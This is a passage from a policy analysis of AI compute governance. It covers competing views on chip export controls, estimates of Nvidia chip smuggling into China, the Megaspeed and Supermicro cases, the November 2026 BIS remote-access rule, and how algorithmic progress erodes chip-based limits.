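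They also think that training compute will become hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the compute used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that failed. If a model keeps learning after release, the total might never stop growing. States could answer these questions differently, and companies would be tempted to choose whichever method kept them below the limit. This weakens one of the strongest points in favour of compute. Officials can easily add up a cluster's computing power, but that total doesn't show how much of it went into a particular model.

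A law on companies could also cover risks that don't come from any model's properties. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check on its managers. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties without choosing among them. At the light end, a company might have to report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in its models. It might also have to appoint a chief risk officer who answers to the board. At the strictest end, it would face constant inspection, much as nuclear power plants do.

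Companies might try to avoid the law by dividing their spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat linked firms as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. They admit that they have no "very good answer" if dangerous abilities spread to developers well below the spending threshold. Their scheme could still use compute, since they suggest that spending on it could trigger the law. Officials would then find the figure in a company's accounts instead of counting its servers. They also don't argue against export controls.

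### Preparing for dangerous abilities to spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect that spread and think governments should prepare for it. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* project uses "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits who can get powerful AI, including export controls on hardware, licences for developers, and bans on publishing weights. They consider these policies unenforceable in the long run because the main techniques are public, governments can easily afford to train advanced models, and training keeps getting cheaper. Officials would therefore need increasingly harsh measures to keep the restrictions working.

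They would put the effort into resilience instead, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For cyberattacks, this means paying people who report security flaws and using AI to test the systems of hospitals, schools and power grids. For biological attacks, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping track of dangerous materials. These defences help whether or not an attacker used AI, and wherever the attacker got the model. In a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they write that a policy of trying to keep the model itself out of reach "relies on a single chokepoint".

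Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from computer security. Automated tools have searched software for flaws for years at a scale no person can match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to the systems being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change was far from smooth, and that at one stage 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites and search engines. Computer security is also a weaker guide to biology, because human bodies can't be repaired as quickly as software. For biological attacks, they rely more on the difficulty of obtaining materials and equipment and of learning laboratory skills.

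In the later essay, they call chip controls a modest intervention and accept that reasonable people can disagree about how far to take them. But they think the controls do little to keep dangerous abilities from the public, because open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. If restrictions can delay public access by only a few months, they say, governments should urgently use that time to prepare.

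Some of their allies see more value in buying time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner wants governments to use "adaptation buffers", the periods between an ability's first appearance in leading models and its wide availability. Chip controls might lengthen these buffers, even if they can't make them permanent. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) presents adaptation as a complement to restrictions. Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung, two of its five authors, also co-wrote the main paper in favour of governing compute. Restriction and adaptation fit together quite well in principle, though they compete for money.

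Narayanan and Kapoor explain why governments neglect resilience. Congress would have to pass laws and provide funding, several agencies would have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, utilities and software companies would have to improve their own defences. They doubt that the US government is good at this kind of work. Restrictions on AI companies are more tempting because the executive branch can often impose them alone. Someone with a budget to spend next year might agree with them about the risks and still choose chips because BIS already exists and knows how to enforce an export rule.

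### Keeping AI from terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, share the concern about terrorists but want to deny them AI at several points. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote it. They think terrorists and small hostile states are too unpredictable to deter, so governments must limit what they can do. The plan has three parts:

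- Compute security. Officials would track every high-end AI chip through licences that name the recipient and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres, and chips could report roughly where they were and shut down in the wrong country.
- Information security. AI companies would protect their weights and research ideas with better computer security and closer vetting of staff. Countries would agree not to publish the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist.
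- AI security. Companies would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and out, and check the identity of customers who want access to sensitive abilities. Governments would test these safeguards.

Chips play a large part in this, and Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat them like enriched uranium. They call for more enforcement officers to check in person, and the head of BIS could use the 100 for almost exactly that. The other two parts of their proposal are necessary because a terrorist group doesn't have to train its own model and could instead steal one, download one, or trick a company's chatbot into helping.

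They don't expect any of this to hold back China. They think it implausible that American AI companies could be made secure against a superpower's spies, because the work would take years and drive away Chinese researchers, who make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most of these companies. They rely instead on deterrence. Each superpower would know that if one of its projects threatened to give it total dominance, its rivals could sabotage that project through cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. They even want China to guard its own chips, as the United States wanted Russia to guard its uranium. Feith's policy is almost the reverse, since his main reason for controlling chips is to keep China short of them.

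Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most directly with the comparison with uranium. They say that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, because the methods are well known and rivals can catch up within months. Hendrycks and colleagues reply, in effect, with a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its performance on standard tests. This shows that developers who use more compute tend to get better models, but not that a particular dangerous ability will always take as much compute as it does now, which matters more for stopping terrorists. The comparison with uranium is more convincing for training at the frontier, where the hardware is scarce, than for running a finished model.

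### Competing instead of restricting

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, goes further and questions whether the United States should hold China back at all. In May 2026 it criticised the bills before Congress that would tighten chip controls, and wrote that controlling the spread of compute is "not the right basket into which to put America's eggs". The group thinks countries gain wealth and power mainly by using new technology throughout their economies. It rejects the idea that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain supreme power, which would justify rationing chips. On this view, American companies should sell as widely as they can and spend the profits on research.

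The group also argues that controls push China towards self-reliance, an objection Feith tried to answer. It cites figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that put Chinese firms' share of the chipmaking equipment sold in China at 35% in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier and less than 15% before the controls. Since December 2025, Chinese factories seeking approval for new capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers. Chinese companies also look for computing power abroad. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was working with a Malaysian cloud company on a project with about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips.

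This evidence is mixed. Chinese toolmakers have gained a larger share of their home market, but by the production estimates Feith cited, Huawei still makes only a tiny fraction as many AI chips as American companies do. The group also says that China hasn't got around every bottleneck. The Malaysian project shows how weak the rules were at the time, but it would be about a hundred times the threshold in BIS's November rule, so its suppliers would now need a licence.

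The group also cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls since 2010 have cost affected American companies $158 billion in market value, compared with $18 billion for their Chinese targets. The cost to American companies is real, but the estimate doesn't measure whether the controls limited China's technology, which was their purpose. It also covers many export controls besides those on AI chips.

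### Where they agree and differ

All of these writers except the Internet Governance Project want some restriction or supervision that chip controls can't provide. Most accept that better algorithms will weaken controls on compute over time. They disagree about how much to rely on chips in the meantime, in large part because their goals differ.

| Position | Role of chips | What it adds or prefers | Main aim |
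|---|---|---|---|
| Chatham House | Large, through thresholds and cloud checks | Control over who runs models | Limiting adversaries' access, with allies |
| Barnett | Main lever | Research limits and reports from developers | Keeping the option to halt development |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | One of three defences, and a central one | Secure weights and safeguards in models | Keeping AI from terrorists |
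| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Small; compute spending could be a trigger | Duties on the largest developers | Overseeing domestic companies |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Modest, and only for a short time | Stronger defences throughout society | Limiting harm from misuse |
| Internet Governance Project | Sell them widely | Wider markets and faster innovation | Keeping American technological leadership |

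Some of these positions combine easily. A government could track chips for Barnett's reasons, supervise large developers as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, and pay to protect hospitals from cyberattacks. But it couldn't follow all of the advice at once. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open releases of models, because competition and wide access help defenders, but they accept that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Barnett considers the publication of a dangerous model's weights almost impossible to undo. Publishing such weights for the sake of resilience would give up part of the option he wants to keep, and chip inspections couldn't restore it.

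## Whether chips can still be found, withheld and counted

Most sceptics of chip controls still give chips some role in AI governance, but that role makes sense only if governments can find, withhold and count chips. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues gave compute their highest grade on all three, but they were considering large clusters. Since then, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has had to deal with much smaller lots of chips going from lawful buyers to China, and with Chinese companies legally renting chips they couldn't buy.

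### How many chips smugglers have moved

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces for controlled chips and found 132 listings (CNAS, 2025). Among listings that gave stock, those for servers averaged about 1,200 graphics processors and those for loose cards about 400. These figures imply that dealers had about 100,000 H100s for sale in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable, and dealers could exaggerate their stock. CNAS used the search and other public reporting to estimate smuggling for all of 2024.

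Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, made a more elaborate estimate in *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). It starts from the fact that every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so an analyst can estimate departures and arrivals separately and expect the two to roughly agree. The estimate is in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a chip's speed on 8-bit numbers.

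To estimate how many chips have been diverted, Epoch AI added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists made public in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases. Its central guess is that authorities and reporters have detected about a quarter of diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. The resulting estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

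For arrivals, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. It allowed for 20 to 200 dealers in 2025, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips, and more during the months when Washington blocked sales of the H20. This gives about 700,000. Blending the two estimates gives about 660,000. The table compares this with estimates by CNAS and the analyst Aqib Zakaria, with 90% ranges in brackets.

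| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The estimates are compatible, but they don't strongly confirm one another because Zakaria started from CNAS's figure, Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method for counting dealers, and the estimates draw on much of the same journalism. Most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling goes undetected. If 80% is detected, most smuggled chips already appear in an indictment or investigation, but if only 10% is, smuggling may have brought China more compute than legal purchases have. On the median estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute and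 3% of the world's, and the amount smuggled each year tripled between 2024 and 2025.

Customs records offer a way to check smuggling estimates without relying on dealers or indictments. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in Epoch AI's largest smuggling case, $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of its median estimate of smuggled chips. But trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and they don't show which chips a server contains.

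Evidence about who ends up with the chips is much thinner. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and reported that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026 (C4ADS, 2026).

### The two largest cases

Two cases account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list. In the larger one, the Justice Department indicted employees of Supermicro, a Californian server maker, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI says prosecutors specifically allege in the indictment that only $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the company in the middle couldn't have housed or used most of the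 servers it bought. The allegations were still unproven when Epoch AI wrote. BIS had put a hold on shipments to that company long before the indictment became public, so officials may know of cases that no outside estimate includes.

David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026, "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on." He called stopping diversion his office's priority, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. By November, the Department of Justice (2026) had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration.

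The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips, installs them at sites in Southeast Asia and rents out their computing power. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, but Nvidia's inventory of its sites found servers equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch AI lists the other 50,000 as possibly diverted, though its model includes the possibility that none were smuggled. Some could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that the inventory missed. Without these 50,000, the public cases on Epoch AI's list would total about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

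BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean officers. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Its joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November 2026 referred to criminal conduct that "may have occurred" and announced no charges against the company.

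Six days later the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). It listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at the same time. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had occurred.

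Newspapers have alleged more than the government has:

- The Wall Street Journal reported that Megaspeed's servers included some that went to a Shanghai company in breach of US controls, according to ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026).
- The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary went on receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* adds Nvidia's reply, which is that the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship to Megaspeed.

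Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer of chips, and an internal Nvidia inquiry found no evidence of diversion, according to ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026).

Finding chips abroad also depends on other governments. Singapore's police had been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025, but they learned of the American interest only on the day of the BIS visit in June. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and to find out whether they had then gone somewhere else, the police needed records from the countries where the servers began and ended their journey. *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, says that Supermicro's cooperation was limited and that repeated requests to the Justice Department and the FBI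 brought little help.

In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over the declarations. They are still investigating the company and six other people. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors rely on fraud law. The charges in Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) concern false statements about server purchases.

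In both cases the known evidence is mostly sales records, inventories and visits. These work best against large buyers and much less well against the small dealers reporters interviewed in 2024, one of whom described customers ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time. These methods are also slow. BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after its agents visited.

### Renting chips that a company can't buy

As most lawyers understood the rules, a Chinese company could legally get the same computing power by remotely renting chips in a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia. The Wall Street Journal's sources said Megaspeed provided this service to Alibaba and described it as legal. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate does not include computing power rented this way.

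Developers could use chips abroad to train models as well as to run them. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell complained to the Commerce Secretary in November 2026 that BIS had left this route open, citing reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips abroad. According to New York Times reporting relayed in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027, with Nvidia servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars, was expected to serve a Chinese technology company.

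BIS now argues that some of these arrangements were never legal. It says an exporter already needed a licence if a Chinese-headquartered company would use more than half of a data centre's computing power. WilmerHale reports that BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to come forward. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable.

### The remote-access rule

The November 2026 rule sets its threshold at 12 million aggregate TPP, or about 758 H100s or 333 B200s. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will provide more than this to barred companies, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. At 30% of peak speed, as in earlier estimates, 758 H100s would take about 17 months to perform the 10^25 operations at which the EU's extra duties begin. A Chinese company below the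 threshold could still run models or train small ones, but it couldn't train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

According to the law firms' summaries, the rule applies based on where the customer has its headquarters, so it applies equally to a data centre in Malaysia, Norway or Japan. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly describes the restrictions as covering data centres located in embargoed countries.

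Several other terms affect how well the rule can work:

- BIS adds together the computing power at "linked" data centres, which share resources and work as a single system.
- The duty continues after the sale. A data centre that later starts serving barred companies above the threshold needs permission, even if someone else imported its chips. Data centres that American companies run abroad get no exemption.
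- Suppliers must check the data centre's customers. If a data centre can't or won't give enough information, the supplier has to treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.
- Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.
- BIS exempts computing power used only for a commercial recommender system, which ranks, filters or suggests products and content, as online shops and social media do. The supplier must report the arrangement, and systems that generate new content don't qualify.

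The exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, which the supplier can't easily see. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. They were tested in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested them on customers who try to disguise their workloads. Training a recommender is also AI training, so a classifier would need to tell different kinds of AI training apart, which these tests didn't measure.

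The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. It exempts recipients with American headquarters or an American parent if the supplier files monthly reports. BIS will judge applications case by case, and the factors include the destination country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS (National Law Review, 2026). This gives these governments a reason to share information with American investigators.

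### BIS's authority over rented computing power

The rule's legal basis is weakest where no chip moves. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. BIS now treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as such a transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack. This contradicts its earlier advice on rented computing power.

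BIS's past actions count against this reading. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. WilmerHale noted in November 2026 that the bill had not become law. BIS also told existing data centres to get a licence within 90 days without identifying which prohibition the licence would lift.

BIS's position is stronger for new shipments. Sending a chip to Malaysia is clearly an export, and licensing exports according to their intended use is ordinary practice. The uncertainty mostly concerns chips that were already abroad when the rule took effect. BIS has some practical power there too, because it threatens to restrict future exports to data centres that ignore the deadline. Operators that expect to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips will probably comply, but those that already have all the chips they want have less reason to. BIS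 will take comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the terms.

### Counting chips after the sale

Chips are as easy to count at the point of sale as Sastry and colleagues expected. BIS will now receive monthly reports for the five countries, which must give the product, its TPP, the quantity, the date, the buyers and their parent companies, and the final destination. Almost everyone else who ships advanced chips there must apply for a licence, so BIS should learn the size of nearly every legal shipment. It previously had no comparable routine, which may be why it had to ask Nvidia for Megaspeed's sales records in May 2025, during an investigation it had opened the year before.

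Chip counts are much less reliable after the sale. Epoch AI publishes some of the most detailed public estimates of who owns the world's AI chips. In April 2026 it corrected an inconsistency that had inflated the total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, according to its *Changelog*. That correction is larger than Epoch's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China. An outside analyst therefore can't measure smuggling by subtracting the chips with known owners from the chips sold, because the errors are as large as the number of smuggled chips.

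Officials may also struggle to track chips. Ansari argues that export controls assume officials can check how chips are used after sale, detect diversion through third countries and prevent equivalent access through the cloud, but that the controls don't provide the means to do any of this. Cloud companies' billing records could fill part of the gap now, since they already include the type of chip and the hours used. But each company sees only its own customers, and the records don't cover chips that a company runs for itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* concludes that Washington can't know how China uses computing power without something like mandatory checks on customers.

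Chips could in principle count their own operations. An H100 already has counters that do this, but they exist for debugging and weren't designed to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chipmakers started now, they would be widespread in about 2032 at the earliest.

### What location checks would add

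A simpler feature would reveal only where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres. A chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, since networks are often slow.

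In the Megaspeed case, replies from the 50,000 unaccounted-for processors could have shown within hours that the chips were still in Southeast Asia. If some had stopped replying, BIS would have learned which buyer to visit, though not where the chips had gone. The feature wouldn't detect Chinese customers renting chips abroad, because a rented chip in Malaysia would correctly report that it is there. A requirement for new exports would also miss chips already abroad, unless manufacturers could add the feature through software.

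The Chip Security Act, a bill on location checks that Congress was considering in April 2026, will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### How well each property has held up

New chips are easier to control than chips already sold, at least outside China. Only a few foundries can make advanced AI chips, and the November rule restricts them further. If a chip's designer comes from China, certain other restricted countries or one of the five newly controlled ones, foundries and packaging firms have lost two of the ways they could show BIS that an advanced chip wasn't a controlled data-centre chip. Firms now also need a licence to ship a data-centre chip to any destination if it was made for a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. These rules apply before a chip has a buyer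 who could divert it.

BIS can't inspect factories inside China, and it can slow their chip production only by withholding tools and memory. How much they produce is also uncertain, since the highest estimate Feith cited for Huawei in 2026 is more than twice the lowest.

| | Finished chips | Rented use | New production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Large lawful sites, yes; diverted chips often late or never | Only through the data centre's records | Yes outside China; roughly inside it |
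| Withheld | Partly: smugglers may have supplied a third of China's compute | Above the threshold since November 2026, on partly uncertain legal grounds | Largely outside China; only indirectly inside it |
| Counted | Well at sale, poorly afterwards | Possible from billing records, but nobody combines them | Well outside China; by rough estimate inside it |

Sastry and colleagues' high ratings for how easily compute can be found, withheld and counted still seem right for new production outside China and for large data centres in cooperative countries. For finished chips elsewhere, all three ratings are too high. Export controls have clearly made chips scarcer and more expensive in China, but they haven't stopped China from getting them.

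Counting looks like the easiest of the three to improve. The main public evidence in the cases of Megaspeed, the Malaysian trade route and Supermicro's customer came from comparing two numbers that should have matched, such as servers bought and servers a buyer could house, or processors imported and processors on site. Officers who reconcile such records could also make chips easier to find and withhold, because they would know sooner which chips to look for and which buyers to refuse.

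## How much a chip limit still limits AI capability

Even if officials knew where every chip was and who was using it, they would control only how many chips a developer had, not how much the developer could do with them. As algorithms improve, developers can do more each year with the same number of chips, and published estimates of how fast this happens differ by a factor of 20. A strict limit keeps today's best abilities out of reach for more than four years at the slowest estimated rate, but for little more than one year at the fastest.

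### Getting more from fewer chips

Most of the gain comes from better software, usually called algorithmic progress. Researchers measure it as the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given level of ability. The name is slightly misleading, because much of the gain may come from better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points to the billions of dollars that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on data, and to the move from raw web pages to filtered and machine-written text. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as the older GPT-3 but did much better on a broad test of knowledge. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

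Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, saves even more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and took 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the stronger model. Distillation therefore helps developers catch up, but somebody else has to train the strong model first. Developers can also adapt a finished model, which Ansari says typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training.

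Another way to reduce training compute is to use more compute when the model runs. Epoch AI lists an estimate that reasoning models, when they first appeared, gave roughly a tenfold gain in training efficiency on science and mathematics tests. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass needs perhaps only 10^24 in one that tries many answers or reasons for longer. None of the training thresholds the paper reviews, including the EU's, counts compute used at run time.

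Run-time compute still comes from chips, so greater reliance on it changes whom a chip limit affects. A company with millions of users needs many chips to give each of them long answers, while someone with a single harmful purpose may need very few. One study of AI-written cyberattacks found that each successful attack cost about $24.

Developers can also spread a training run over several data centres. Each site trains a copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites combine their results from time to time. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that newer methods cut the communication between sites by a factor of as much as 500, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. OpenAI and Google have trained models across several data centres. Start-ups have trained models of about 10 billion parameters on processors on different continents, though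 these did worse on tests than other models of their size. Spreading out a run makes a scattered stock of chips more useful and a large run harder to find, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips needed, so it weakens inspections more than export controls.

Finally, a developer can buy chips that the United States doesn't control, which for now are mostly Huawei's. The evidence from China below includes them.

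### How fast the need for chips falls

Barnett's range for the yearly fall in compute, from 3 to 60 times, combines studies that measured different things. The low figure comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which covered only the first stage of training, for models from 2012 to 2023. The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 post by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works.

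Scher used a combined score from ten tests to sort models released since 2023 into levels of ability. For each level, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far and measured how fast the compute needed fell. The rate ranged from about twofold a year at one level to nearly 30,000-fold a year at another, with a weighted average of about 60 and a median of 16. Scher's best guess is 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

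A critic replied that such scattered results show the method is unreliable. The critic also thought that developers of recent models were more likely to have tuned them to the tests, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. But the critic agreed that 3 was too low, and expected the compute needed for one high level of ability to fall about 13-fold over the following year.

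Epoch AI's estimate of December 2025 falls between the two ends. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on one scale of ability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that a model's ability C depends on its training compute F and the quality of its training recipe b:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The number k shows how much ability a developer gains from more compute without changing the recipe. They estimated it from three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which contains models of several sizes built in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same ability with a better recipe, a developer can therefore reduce compute each year by a factor of

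e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only 12 models. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall each year, and Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold fall. Across the model families, the plausible annual fall ranges from a factor of 1, meaning no progress, to a factor of 50. Ho and colleagues also excluded known distilled models, so their method may understate how quickly a developer who can distil will catch up.

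To see what these rates mean for a chip limit, take a training run that keeps 100,000 H100s busy for 39 days. At 30% of peak speed, that is about 10^26 operations. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years the same ability takes

chips = 100,000 / g^t

If the number of chips the run needs falls by a factor of 3 each year, it needs about 33,000 after one year, 11,000 after two, 3,700 after three and 1,200 after four. After about four and a half years it needs 750, which is close to the threshold of about 758 H100s in the November 2026 remote-access rule. If the number falls by a factor of 60 each year, the run needs about 1,700 chips after one year and 750 less than three months later.

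| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Range | Years until the run needs 750 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 4.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 2.7 |
| Epoch AI's essay | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 2.1 |
| Scher's best guess | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 1.6 |
| Scher's weighted average | 60 times | none given | 1.2 |

The calculation assumes that the chip and the length of the run stay the same, but both will change. Newer chips do more, which makes the run cheaper but doesn't loosen BIS's rule, because the rule counts TPP, not the number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the yearly gain in computing power per dollar at about 1.3 times. At the slow rate, the cost of the run would therefore fall to the price of 750 of today's chips in about 3.6 years.

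A developer could also use fewer chips for longer. With 750 chips running for 390 days, it could start training once software improvements had shrunk the job to what 7,500 chips could do in 39 days. If software improved 3-fold a year, the model would be ready after about 3.4 years, a year earlier than if the developer had waited until 750 chips could finish in 39 days. If software improved 60-fold a year, the long run would finish about five months later than the short one, because waiting would shrink the job so quickly.

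### Why the leader can stay ahead

Heim and colleagues' reply, that the leader benefits from the same improvements, comes from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The paper describes two effects of every gain in efficiency. The access effect makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect gives every developer a better model for the same money. If all developers get the same improvements, the one with the most compute tends to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones.

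According to Pilz and colleagues, the leader's advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling, as it did for programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. It disappears for any model whose weights the leader publishes. It grows if the leader keeps its best methods secret or increases its spending faster than others do.

The time gap between a leader and its rival can shrink even if the ratio of their compute stays the same. A developer with a tenth of the leader's chips can match the leader's present ability once better software has cut the compute needed tenfold. If the developer gets no more chips, that takes about 25 months when the compute needed falls threefold a year, 15 months when it falls sixfold and 7 months when it falls 60-fold. Compute for the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to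 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the smaller developer's stock of chips grew that fast, it would catch up with the leader's present ability in 10 months at the threefold rate and 5 months at the 60-fold rate. Export controls are meant to stop that growth. On these figures, a perfect control adds 15 months to a rival's delay if software improves at the slower rate, but only two months at the faster one.

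Software gains may favour the leader even more, because some improvements help most in large training runs. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a small run and 26 times less in a run 30 times bigger. If the trend held, it would need over 20,000 times less in a large modern run, though Epoch AI notes that this extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If much of the progress works this way, someone with 750 chips gets less of it than the formula assumes, and the limit lasts longer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms eventually stop helping a developer whose compute doesn't grow.

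The same paper suggests that developers short of compute might look for methods that work well in small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. A chip limit could therefore encourage research that weakens the limit. Better data may also help small runs as much as large ones. Epoch AI thinks data explains more of the recent progress, because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

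Chip limits may also slow a rival's research. University of Chicago researchers found that the biggest algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and test, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Final training runs account for only a minority of what AI companies spend on research compute, according to a headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A developer can avoid using much of this compute by copying published methods, but not if it wants to get ahead of everyone else.

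### Reaching a danger level and keeping a lead

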